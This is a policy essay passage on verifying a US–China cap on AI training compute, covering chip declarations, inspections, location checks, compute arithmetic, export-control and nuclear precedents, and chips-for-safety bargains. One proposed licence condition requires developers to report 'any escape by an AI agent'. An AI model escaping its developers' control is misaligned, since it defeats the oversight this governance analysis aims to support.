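The United States and China could start by declaring every large cluster, giving its location, owner, power supply and number of chips. Each could check the other's list against satellite images, electricity use and chipmakers' sales records. Smuggled chips make this harder because they are missing from the sales records or listed in the wrong country, and China would have to either admit to having them or leave them out of its declaration. To check the number of Chinese-made chips, the United States would also need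 China to open its factories' records.

Inspectors would then visit data centres, where they could count chips, check serial numbers and install meters or seals without reading anyone's code. But a country might refuse to let a rival's officials into one also used for military work. If it excluded such sites, the other side would suspect that the forbidden training was happening there.

Location checks could show whether chips had moved between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate, which it attributes to a Georgetown University research centre, that in practice the method is accurate to about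 20 miles at best. The method cannot distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip.

Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, software that reports a chip's identity and location, and customers use it on more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use the software. But the software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's newer chips, and a well-resourced adversary might fake a location. China would also hesitate to install American monitoring software. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

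Checking what a chip has computed is harder still. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and that the developer keep records of the training run. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the declared run. If a developer used one chip in 50 for a forbidden run, inspectors who picked 200 chips at random would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used for it. The method needs secure hardware that existing chips may lack, and inspectors would have to repeat parts of the training without learning the developer's secrets.

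### How many chips does it take?

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The leading companies have already passed that figure, so a cap on new models would have to be higher, but 10²⁶ is a convenient example.

The table assumes that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity, and that the chips run continuously. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 32,000 chips, that is 90 days. The table also assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

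| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | 10.4 years | 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 45 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

At 30 per cent of capacity, 32,000 chips would need 120 days. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so about 14,000 of them could finish in 90 days.

The 760 chips that trigger the new American rule could not train such a model in any useful time. The threshold is low because the United States wants to limit how much computing power Chinese companies have in total, including for running models. Inspectors enforcing a mutual cap on training could ignore data centres of that size and concentrate on the far fewer that draw tens of megawatts.

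### When training gets cheaper or spreads out

A cap on computing power can slow the development of the most advanced models, but it cannot permanently keep today's abilities out of reach, because better algorithms gradually reduce the computation those abilities require. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 32,000 chips for 90 days now would need 4,000 in two years and 500 in four, fewer than the 760 in the American rule. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would eventually have to inspect thousands of ordinary data centres.

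Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. About 42 data centres with 760 H100s each have as many chips as the 32,000-chip cluster, but none looks unusual from above. In ordinary training, chips exchange data constantly, so separating them slows the work. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer before sharing its results. In 2024 Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers in several countries. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it does not show that anyone can train a frontier model this way without a large penalty.

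Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, because many sites can generate attempts at a problem and send back only the results. Inspectors could look for unusual traffic between data centres or add up the chips one company rents, as the American rule does for linked sites. But a company that rents through 40 shell companies would be hard to catch, and the chips it used could be back in ordinary use the next day.

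### CoCom, Wassenaar and nuclear inspectors

The main Cold War precedent for denying technology to rivals is CoCom, an informal committee through which the United States and its allies decided from 1950 what to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. It eventually had 17 members. Each could veto another's request to sell a restricted item, but CoCom relied on national governments to catch smugglers. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make submarine propellers quieter, fitted with controllers from a Norwegian company. CoCom could limit Soviet access to technology without Soviet agreement, but only if its members all feared the Soviet Union enough to give up sales.

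CoCom closed in 1994, and two years later 33 governments, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. It now has 42 members, not including China. The members agree on lists of sensitive goods by consensus, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and cannot veto another member's. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its membership made adding new technologies to the lists much harder. The United States and several allies instead adopted similar national controls on goods such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment.

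An agreement to withhold technology is weaker when a likely target has to consent to the controls, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A similar agreement on AI that included China would have trouble restricting anything China wanted. The MATCH Act is closer to CoCom in its aim, but it relies more on American pressure than on a shared decision. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023, but ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a stake in how far the controls go.

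Nuclear safeguards are the best-known model for checking compliance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check those declarations with the help of cameras and seals. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Suppliers agreed to put this right in writing, even though the technology is dangerous, because the states claiming it accepted inspections and promised not to build weapons, whereas the states seeking access through the Dubai clause offered nothing in exchange.

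Nuclear inspections have had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained broader powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in states that accept them. Chips would be harder to police than uranium because a chip that has run a forbidden calculation looks like any other, whereas uranium can leave traces that inspectors find long after the work has stopped.

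The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and mostly exempts them from inspection. A limit on frontier AI that exempted the United States and China would miss its main purpose. The 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent here, because each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. But missiles are easier to recognise than training runs, and the two governments were giving up weapons they already had, while a limit on AI would require the United States and China to give up a lead that each hopes to gain.

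### Chips in return for safety commitments

The United States could offer China some access to chips in return for commitments on safety. Under chip controls, China has little to lose by refusing to cooperate on safety, and access would give it something to lose. Access might also reduce smuggling, because a company that can get chips legally has less reason to pay a middleman, and legal chips are easier to locate.

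Renting computing power to Chinese developers would be safer for the United States than selling them chips. For example, the United States could license a data centre in Singapore to rent 20,000 chips to a Chinese developer, on condition that the developer let independent evaluators test its models before release and report any escape by an AI agent. If the developer broke its promise, the operator could cut off its access the same day, whereas nobody can recover chips that are already in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule on remote access would allow such a bargain, because officials review licences case by case and could attach conditions to them. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and Treasury secretary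 Bessent has been involved in the AI talks with China.

The same features make the offer less attractive to China. Chinese developers would depend on computers that a rival could watch and switch off, so they would probably keep their most sensitive work on chips at home, where the conditions would not apply. China may also want American chips less than Washington assumes. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China under licences that the United States began to allow in December 2025, and Nvidia has since stopped selling them there. The United States allowed those sales without publicly asking China for any commitment on AI safety.

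American critics can point out that a country would benefit from extra computing power immediately, even if its promises in return later proved worthless. India, for example, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Rewarding safety commitments with computing power could also encourage governments to withhold cooperation they would have offered anyway. Companies that want to sell chips would have an interest in describing weak commitments as strong.

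Congress might block a deal anyway. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi when the two met in September. The chip bills have bipartisan support. If the AI Overwatch Act passed, Trump could not offer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, and China would have reason to doubt any promise of other advanced chips until a 30-day review ended.

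A small exchange is therefore more realistic than a grand one. A Chinese company might accept outside testing or report accidents in return for licensed rental, since neither would burden it much. China is very unlikely to cap its own training in return for rental while the United States stays ahead. To get that cap, the United States would have to accept the same limit and inspectors.

Bargains should be easier with countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which cannot make advanced chips and are not competing to build the best model. They could accept inspections of their data centres and report incidents promptly in return for reliable export licences for chips, much as states without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards. Such agreements would make smuggling harder and give more governments experience of checking data centres, but they would not limit what the two leading countries could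 train.
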